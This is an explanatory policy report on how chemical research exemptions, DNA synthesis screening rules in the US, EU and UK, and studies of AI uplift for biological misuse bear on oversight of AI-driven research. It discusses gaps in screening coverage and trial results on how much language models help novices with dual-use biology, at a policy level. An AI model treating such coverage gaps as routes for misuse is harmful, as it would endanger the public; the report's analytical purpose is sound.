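The law defines "small quantities" as no more than the research reasonably needs. *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* (1986), an EPA bulletin for manufacturers, gives examples ranging from one pound of a dye additive to 80,000 barrels of shale oil from a pilot plant, which would weigh more than 10,000 tonnes. A company that makes over 100 kilograms of a research substance in a year must record the substance's identity, the amount made and where it went, and keep the records for five years.

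The exemption ends when anyone uses the substance for a commercial purpose other than research. Researchers can sell it to each other. But leftovers can be used as fuel or to make other chemicals, and a finished article made during genuine research, such as a dyed carpet, can be sold. Consumers could therefore buy a carpet containing a new dye before the EPA knew about the dye, but they could not buy paint containing it, because paint does not count as an article.

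Non-commercial research at universities and other non-profit institutions is outside the notification rules altogether, unless it is "for eventual commercial purposes."

### The European thresholds

Unlike American law, REACH sets a specific quantity. Its registration threshold of one tonne a year applies to the company as a whole, not to each laboratory, according to ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017). Research below that level must take place under controlled conditions, with measures limiting people's exposure and releases to the environment.

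Some duties apply to much smaller amounts. When a university sends a sample to another institute, EU law treats the sample as placed on the market. The sender must work out from the available information whether the substance is hazardous. If it is, the sender must label it, provide a safety data sheet and report its hazard classification to the EU's public inventory, even if the sample weighs only a gram.

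A company that needs a tonne or more of a substance to develop a product or process can notify ECHA instead of registering it. The exemption lasts five years, and ECHA can extend it for up to five more, or ten for medicines and for substances that never reach the market. Only the company and the customers named in its notification may use the substance. None of it may reach the general public, and the company must collect what is left at the end. ECHA can also set conditions for handling it.

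### One pigment, from ten grams to export

Suppose a paint company with laboratories in Ohio and Germany invents a blue pigment that does not fade in sunlight. The pigment is not on the US or EU chemical inventory, and nothing suggests that it is unusually dangerous.

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ten grams in the laboratory | No notice to the EPA; qualified supervision and careful handling | No registration; controlled conditions; hazard labelling if a hazardous sample leaves the company |
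| One tonne a year | Still exempt if the research needs that much, with records of production and use | Registration, or a five-year notification for development work |
| Sale to paint makers | Notice 90 days before commercial manufacture, or 30 days for up to ten tonnes a year | Registration at one tonne a year or more; hazard labelling at any quantity |
| Export | Export controls apply to the goods; usually no new-chemical notice if the company makes the pigment solely for export | EU export controls apply; exported pigment still counts towards the one-tonne threshold |

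The two systems differ most at the second and third stages. An American company making a tonne for weathering tests needs no permission, while a German one must file with ECHA. But the German company could sell 900 kilograms a year to paint makers without registering, whereas in the United States the first commercial batch requires a notice, whatever the batch's size.

Under the shorter American notice, described in eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, a company still may not start production until the EPA confirms that the substance qualifies. The agency must refuse if it finds that the substance may cause serious harm to health or the environment under the expected conditions. A rule change made PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, ineligible for this notice, but the research exemption does not exclude them.

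Exporting a new chemical involves another set of officials. *Exemptions From TSCA §5 PMN Requirements*, a legal guide, lists substances made solely for export among those that need no new-chemical notice. If the Ohio laboratory sends its ten grams to the German one, the German laboratory becomes an importer and must classify and label the pigment, even for its own use. An ordinary pigment would rarely need an American export licence, but the company has to check, because the research exemption in chemicals law does not apply to export law.

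### Fundamental research and export controls

Export controls also cover knowledge, such as the recipe for the pigment, unless the exclusion for fundamental research applies. According to guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the exclusion covers only technical data, and researchers lose it if they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members.

A sponsor can sometimes review a paper before publication without ending the exclusion, for example by holding it back briefly while filing for a patent. Even when a company keeps its results proprietary and the BIS rules apply, sharing those results may not require a licence.

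The University of Akron warns its staff in *Fundamental Research* that the exclusion does not cover physical shipments, research done outside the United States, or controlled information that someone else supplied for the project. A professor could therefore publish how to make a new alloy and still need to check the rules before sending a sample abroad.

These controls apply to a company that keeps its list of AI-designed materials secret, but may not apply to a competitor that publishes a similar list. The EU AI Act can have the opposite effect, since publishing a research model may end its exemption, and neither rule depends on how dangerous the result is.

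### What GNoME predicted

In November 2023, two papers in the same issue of Nature suggested that the supply of new materials would soon grow enormously. The first described GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict whether a crystal is stable, meaning that it could not reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a search through more than a billion candidate crystal structures, generated partly by swapping elements in known crystals. The researchers used neural networks to estimate the candidates' energies and discarded the unpromising ones. They checked the rest with a slower physics calculation and used the results to train the networks for the next round. After six rounds, the calculation confirmed over 80 percent of the selected structures as stable,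 up from less than 6 percent at the start.

The project found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were less stable than other new finds, leaving 381,000 new entries on the final list. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same measure. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

The 80 percent figure measures agreement between a fast calculation and a slow one, not the share of these crystals that a chemist could make. The 736 matches are better evidence that the crystals can be made, but they make up a tiny part of the list.

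Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, welcomed the approach but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They examined 250 entries from a published selection and ten chosen at random from the full database, and found that each of the ten resembled a known structure. The model had often placed two nearly identical metals in separate, orderly positions. In a real crystal, the atoms would probably mix at random, making the supposedly new compound a variant of a familiar one. The calculation does not account for this mixing because it is effectively done at absolute zero, where there is no heat to disturb the order.

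### What A-Lab made

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and X-ray measurements showed what had formed. The team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

Outside chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials with their atoms mixed, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026).

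The team then checked the measurements by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four for which the X-ray data were inconclusive, leaving 36 successes from 57 attempts. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." The correction supports the claim that robots can make inorganic compounds with little human help, but not that they discovered dozens of new ones.

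Predictions from other databases have also done poorly in the laboratory. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds from three databases that list them as stable or nearly stable. They made three new compounds with a predicted structure and a fourth with a new but different structure. Ten others formed versions in which elements predicted to be separate had mixed. The team used a single quick method, melting the ingredients with an electric arc, so some of the failed compounds might form by another route. They describe an earlier study in which chemists made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one family that was already well understood.

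If developers had to notify an authority of every predicted crystal, they would report a huge number of substances, most of which won't exist and some of which chemists already know. Making a substance is a better regulatory trigger here than predicting it.

### Automated laboratories in 2026

Making substances has also become faster. A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). Its robots run overnight, and when a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from home and looks through the laboratory's cameras. People still set the direction of the research and check the results.

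It can also work with a wider range of materials. The first version worked in ordinary air, which ruled out many useful materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes a second system that is sealed off from the air and makes candidate battery materials with the help of language models. *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development* reports that a new platform at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany can investigate thousands of variants of materials for solar cells and similar devices.

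Language models have also begun to do some of the interpretation. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let a system run 18 experiments on thin films of a common battery material. It produced good films and a written explanation of how temperature affected them, which a scientist could test. Most earlier systems returned only the best samples.

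As written, the exemptions fit such laboratories well. If a commercial laboratory made ten grams of a different compound every hour for a year, it would produce 8,760 compounds with a total weight of about 88 kilograms. No single compound would come near the 100 kilograms at which American rules require production records, or the European threshold of one tonne.

The American requirement for a qualified supervisor is harder to apply. The EPA wrote in its 1986 bulletin that this person need not be physically present during testing, so a student watching by camera might satisfy the requirement. But the agency also requires direct supervision that protects people as well as a normal laboratory does. A technician who opens a jammed machine in the morning needs that protection, although nobody needs much while the room is empty overnight.

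### How much harm the gap could cause

Most of the plausible harms grow with exposure, so the thresholds suit them fairly well. Robots can reduce the exposure of the few people who handle a toxic new compound in the laboratory. The public faces a greater risk if a toxic substance goes into production, but by then American law requires a notice and European law usually requires registration.

Persistent chemicals are more troublesome because small releases can build up over decades. Research quantities still contribute little compared with factories, and waste rules apply to them. Europe's per-substance threshold may be a bigger problem if AI helps companies develop many specialised chemicals, each sold in amounts below a tonne. Their combined release could be considerable without any of them needing registration. That gap would be in the rules on sales, and examining the AI model would not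 fix it.

Workplace accidents are the most immediate concern. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a safety hazard, whereas a wrong sentence from a language model is merely undesirable. An automated furnace could repeat a mistake many times before anyone noticed. Workplace safety law applies even when a chemical is exempt, so a regulator could address this risk by setting standards for the machines, without changing the exemptions for research chemicals.

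The risk of military use does not depend on exposure. A heat-resistant alloy could be useful in both a power station and a missile, and a small sample or a good recipe may be enough for a foreign laboratory to copy the alloy. Export controls can stop the sample and sometimes the recipe, but they do not apply to published fundamental research. Governments have accepted that risk for decades in return for open science. Faster discovery increases it, although laboratory results so far suggest that finding a useful material is still much harder than predicting a stable one.

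None of the studies of GNoME, A-Lab and later systems reports deliberate misuse. The failures they record are misidentified compounds, exaggerated novelty and broken equipment. This is only weak reassurance, because the researchers were studying chemistry and not looking for misuse. But a new pigment or battery material cannot multiply as a virus can, so there is less reason to check materials research before anyone makes anything.

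### Safe and sustainable by design

The EU does have one measure aimed at this early stage. In December 2022 the European Commission recommended a framework called "safe and sustainable by design" to companies, universities and national governments. Researchers who follow it consider a chemical's hazards while they can still change the design, before spending years and a lot of money on it.

The assessment starts with the hazards of the substance, then considers the risks to workers who make it and to people and the environment when it is used. It also covers environmental effects over the life cycle, from raw materials to waste. Researchers can add social and economic effects. In the pigment project, the chemists might discard every candidate that contains a toxic heavy metal before making any of them, and later compare the energy needed to produce the rest.

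The framework suits AI because software can apply a hazard filter to thousands of structures as easily as to ten. The framework can also influence a design long before REACH requires a registration. But it is voluntary, so a company that skips the assessment or does it badly breaks no law. Reliable data are scarcest at the start, so an early assessment of a new substance depends heavily on predictions. The framework also addresses ordinary production and use, so it would do little to stop someone who wanted a harmful material.

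GNoME's developers had screened its list for stability, but a crude filter by element could have improved it further. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 41,667 entries, about 11 percent of the database, that contain scarce or highly radioactive elements. Removing them would have required no new science and would have spared chemists from sorting through materials that hardly anyone could safely use.

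## DNA synthesis screening as a later check

One argument against regulating AI in early-stage research is that biology, like materials research, needs checks only when someone makes something. A virus that exists only as a computer file can't infect anyone. Somebody has to build it first, which usually means ordering synthetic DNA or RNA. If suppliers check those orders, according to this argument, they will stop a dangerous design whichever software produced it.

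A single check on DNA orders can cover designs from any AI model, including one that its developer published years ago and can no longer withdraw. Reviewers also see only the small share of designs that someone wants to make. In 2006 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended concentrating on the point when a customer orders DNA and a digital sequence becomes physical material. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still consider this the most important point for intercepting misuse. But screening can replace earlier oversight only if suppliers check nearly all orders and check them well.

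### How a supplier checks an order

The makers of H-7, the hay fever tablet, ordered the gene for a human protein. A supplier that screens its orders would first confirm that the company exists and that the buyer works there. Basic checks can use an institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Software would then look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It would find none in an ordinary human gene, so the supplier would send the order.

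Suppose instead that a university group working on a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software flags the order, and an employee has to judge it. The employee may ask what the gene is for and whether the university's biosafety office knows about the project. If the answers are convincing, the supplier fills the order and keeps a record. If not, it can refuse and alert the authorities.

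Screening software alone could not determine whether an order is legitimate, because a vaccine developer and an attacker might want the same gene. The software also raises false alarms and misses some dangerous sequences. Zakaria and colleagues attribute these errors partly to incomplete reference data.

Companies developed DNA screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and the US government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agreed on a common protocol. But screening costs money and takes time, so a supplier that screens carefully can lose customers to one that doesn't. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and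 Tessa Alexanian, calls this a collective action problem.

In 2024 the White House tried to change those incentives by making screening a condition of federal research funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first requirements were due to take effect on April 26, 2025. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They released the replacement 15 months late.

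### The US policy of November 5, 2026

Under the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." The same rule covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The following account of how the policy divides the work comes from two guides, CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* CITI Program provides compliance training for researchers, and NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit security organisation.

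| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Federally funded researchers and institutions | Buy only from Adherent Suppliers |
| Suppliers | Send orders above a minimum length to a verified screener; check customers; report flagged orders; keep records for at least eight years |
| Screeners, which run the sequence checks | Pass verification by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI |
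| NIST | Write the standards; verify and test screeners |
| Health and agriculture departments | Maintain a public list of Adherent Suppliers |
| Developers of AI design tools | None in that role |

The biggest change since 2024 is that NIST, the government's measurement institute, will set the screening standards and test performance. Previously, suppliers mainly vouched for their own screening. NIST must maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, probe screeners and suppliers for weaknesses, and standardise how and when they report suspicious orders.

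Much of the policy's value depends on how well NIST does this. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure what a screening tool can detect, a mandate could become a compliance exercise that adds little security. They think such methods are now emerging. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding," and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money is guaranteed. Endy still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science.

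A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This goes considerably further than the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale of these machines. The requirement applies only to new machines, but many laboratories already own older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to.

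Officials will phase in the requirements over 340 days, which puts full implementation around October 11, 2027. As of early December 2026, funded laboratories do not yet have to buy from the official list, but CITI Program advises them to begin assessing how the rules will affect their work. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how the industry consortium will adapt its own protocol. Once the requirements apply, violations can bring the same penalties as under the July research policy.

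The Congressional Research Service notes that these responsibilities fall on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily on the developers" of biological design tools or the AI models behind them. A company's duties depend on its role. A federally funded company that designs proteins with its own model has duties when it buys DNA to make them, but the policy does not require it to assess the model before using it or to tell NIST before publishing it.

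Screening also provides little information about models. A supplier sees the sequence and the customer, but normally can't tell from an order which software designed the sequence or what else that software can do. Even a supplier that caught every dangerous order might never learn that several of them were designed with the same tool.

### Buyers the policy does not cover

NTI's main criticism is that the policy applies only to recipients of federal research funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals without such funding can buy from any supplier. Officials are supposed to implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders," but NTI found no mechanism to enforce this.

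The makers of H-7 have no federal grant, so the policy does not cover their order for the human gene. This gap hardly matters for a hay fever drug, but it matters more for work on dangerous organisms. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That estimate covers legitimate research, and someone planning an attack is even less likely to depend on a federal grant.

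Private buyers may still benefit from the policy indirectly. A supplier with both kinds of customers may find it easier to screen everybody, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will. NTI agrees this could happen but stresses that nothing requires it. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Coverage outside the United States is harder to judge. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide. The share of orders screened could be higher, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones were inconsistent. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the industry consortium even though China has no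 national screening rules. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries, however, described little or no screening by the suppliers they used.

The policy is also easier to undo than a law. A future administration can revise it, as the current one did with the 2024 framework.

### The bills and the open letter

The leading proposal to extend screening to the private market came before the policy. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment, according to a summary on Congress Docket. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, explains that all suppliers that sell to American customers would have to screen, and that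 the government would set up audits and tests that imitate an adversary.

Under a law like this, the supplier's sale would trigger regulation instead of the buyer's grant. H-7's makers would then get the same check as a university. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers, who buy perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

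A related House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026 and is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the measure.

Industry support makes passage more likely. In June 2026 researchers, security experts and company leaders published an open letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. FAI, one of the organisers, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers.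 In the letter, published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories conceded that the evidence on how much risk AI currently poses is mixed.

Both industries have an interest in the proposal. The AI executives endorsed a rule whose costs would fall mainly on other companies, and the DNA manufacturers that already screen would no longer have to compete with firms that don't. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and the letter's signers did not ask Congress to choose between screening DNA and overseeing AI. In the same month, Anthropic proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons.

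A universal rule could still favour large suppliers, because they can afford compliance more easily. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services would help small suppliers, who could then avoid building their own systems. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would themselves support innovation and make it harder for established firms to bend the rules in their favour.

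### The European proposal and British guidance

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of the European Biotech Act, a much wider law meant to strengthen the biotechnology industry. The screening rules would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. An annex lists the sensitive technologies and sequences that would be subject to controls and traceability, according to EESC (2026), an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups.

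National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Regulators could therefore act against suppliers directly, whereas the American policy works mainly through customers who fear losing their grants. Enforcement could vary between countries, since an inexperienced national authority might struggle to audit screening software.

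The EU's proposed screening rules are not law yet. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the regulation that contains them (European Parliament, *European Biotech Act*). On June 16, 2026, health ministers agreed a position on a companion directive but only held a first debate on the regulation (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*). Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

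The United Kingdom published screening guidance in October 2024. It covers customers, sequences, doubtful orders and benchtop machines, which is similar to what other governments want. But compliance is voluntary, and unlike the American rules, the guidance isn't tied to research funding. Zakaria and colleagues cite analyses for Britain and the EU in which doing nothing cost substantially more than screening. Such results depend heavily on assumptions about how likely a rare disaster is.

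| Measure | Orders covered | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Those from buyers with federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding; False Claims Act | Being phased in until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Those placed with any supplier that sells to US customers | Binding rules, audits and testing | Before Congress |
| EU Biotech Act | Those placed with any supplier that makes or sells in the EU | Audits; penalties of up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
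| UK guidance | All, if the supplier chooses to follow it | None | Published in 2024; voluntary |

The Senate bill and the EU proposal would each require a check on privately funded laboratories, but the two measures governments have already adopted do not.

### What screening can replace

For most biological research, screening DNA orders is a reasonable substitute for reviewing designs while they exist only on a computer. If a university uses a model to propose a thousand versions of an enzyme and orders DNA for ten, the supplier can routinely check those ten. A committee that had to approve all thousand would delay the work and find almost no problems. For this kind of research, screening supports the decision in the July research policy not to prohibit purely computational work.

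Relying on screening alone to stop a dangerous design is much harder to justify than relying on later tests to catch a bad drug candidate. Drug tests measure what a compound does, whereas screening software assesses a sequence using what scientists already know about others. AI-designed sequences can be harder to recognise, and major suppliers have updated their tools in response, as Zakaria and colleagues report. If the customer intends harm, screening the DNA order may also be the only official check before the organism exists, so there may be no later chance to correct a mistake.

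People who work on screening do not generally claim that it is enough. Zakaria and colleagues describe it as one of several imperfect layers, alongside export controls, laboratory biosafety and the governance of AI design tools. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but calls it one tool among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. She also points out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways besides synthesizing it.

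Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. These targets are ambitious given the current market, but meeting them could still leave nearly a fifth of suppliers without full screening. Anyone who argues that early-stage AI needs no oversight because suppliers will catch dangerous designs is therefore assuming a better system than one of screening's strongest supporters expects by 2030.

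The day after the White House released its policy, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, called it a big step towards Sentinel Bio's goals but warned that screening might become less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio is starting a second programme on other physical steps, beginning with contract research companies and automated laboratories. It also wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. These measures would add protection without restricting what researchers do on a computer, and some could help even if a supplier had failed to catch a dangerous order.

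None of them would show what a model can do before its developer releases it. A supplier sees a model's designs only when someone orders them, one order at a time. By then the developer may have published the model, and refusing an order does not affect the copies others have already downloaded.

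## Whether the gap raises biological risk

A published model adds to biological risk only if it helps someone do harm that they couldn't have done, or would have found harder, without it. The gaps in the law don't settle that, since many activities go unexamined without endangering anyone. The case that this gap is dangerous needs four premises:

1. AI used in research materially increases people's ability to cause biological harm.
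2. Harmful work does not pass through product approval.
3. Other laws and checks do not reliably catch it.
4. Oversight at the research stage would catch some of it.

The last premise is easy to forget, but if oversight of early research would catch nothing, its absence doesn't affect the risk, however dangerous the models are. Harm here includes both accidents and attacks, and some premises are much more convincing for one than for the other.

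### What language models add

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous biological agents widely accessible. However, the exercise had no comparison group using the internet alone.

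*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies of language models and based a sceptical case on weaknesses like this. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but without enough detail for outsiders to judge it. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor.

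Peppin and colleagues also stressed the physical work that remains after someone obtains the information, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for experiments that followed the whole chain of steps. Their reading of the evidence was fair in 2024. A few of them worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models, but most did not.

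Researchers have since run better experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Depending on the condition, participants could use several leading models from 2025 or only the internet. They were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also outscored experts who had no AI on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed.

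The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. The design had weaknesses. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice problems, all of them knew when they were allowed to use AI, and a few found some of the questions online. These flaws make the exact figure doubtful but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

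*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no technical instruction.

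Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either slightly hindering people or substantially helping them.

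Although the trial was large for its field, too few people finished for it to settle the question. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

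Other trials have been smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025 with eight and ten participants (CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another, in which the AI company Reflection compared how well its Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan.

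| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Leaned towards the AI group, but too small to tell |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | 5.2 percent completion with AI, 6.6 percent without; no significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
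| Reflection, 2026 | A small group of novices | Written plan | No statistically significant difference between the two models |

Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but its trial doesn't support that conclusion. The group was small and included one extreme result, so the trial can't rule out an effect. It also compared two models with each other, which doesn't show how much either helps beyond the internet alone. Anthropic had reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in its own planning exercise, according to the same list of trials.

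### Why the laboratory trial found so little

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, a co-author of the Active Site trial recalled in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Why, then, did such models help so little with laboratory work?

One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable chatbot may not remove it.

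The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' chats and notebooks for one task, which began with a decision made entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this decision right. Of these, 12 (21 percent) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41 percent.

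They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so the trial is less reassuring about current models. But the 29 may have been the more capable participants to begin with, in which case the 41 percent overstates how much better advice would have helped the others. Only a new trial could settle this, and Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

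Scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit where Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this work, have also questioned how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in days to months, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that sceptics overstate the barrier by treating the two as one. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022 alone.

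The Active Site trial partly supports each side. More than half of each group succeeded at one task that the trial's designers expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. Yet only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, even though the trial provided materials and a fully equipped laboratory.

Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than a novice, because that person can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. Published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, so the evidence is thinnest for people with this training.

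Developers have become less confident that their newest models can't help with dangerous research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with weapons as a precaution. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were still well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for current models, so it restricts many more biological requests. Anthropic can test its own models, and it reports uncertainty rather than a finding that they provide such help.

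### What biological AI models add

The participants in these trials used chatbots, so none of the trials measured biological AI models. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" to distinguish such models from language models, because their risks differ. A language model can explain a field to someone who doesn't know it, while a biological AI model produces predictions or designs that are of little use to anyone who can't interpret and build them. Biological AI models are therefore more likely to extend what skilled people can do.

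Peppin and colleagues examined these models separately and found them too unreliable to help an attacker much. Even AlphaFold's predicted protein structures worked less well than measured ones in some kinds of drug design. That assessment is now dated because researchers have since built working bacteriophages from AI-designed genomes.

But a virus that infects bacteria is very different from one that threatens people. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen and researchers confirmed the design in the laboratory. They also cite work suggesting that one leading model produces workable bacteriophage genomes only if they closely resemble known ones. Predicting a protein's structure, improving a known sequence and generating a whole genome are separate achievements, and novelty alone doesn't make a sequence dangerous.

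These models are worrying partly because they are easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Assessors looked closely at 57 of the most advanced and classed some as potentially dangerous. Of the potentially dangerous tools, 61.5 percent were fully open source. That is a percentage of a small group, but a single release was enough to make each of those open-source tools available to anyone.

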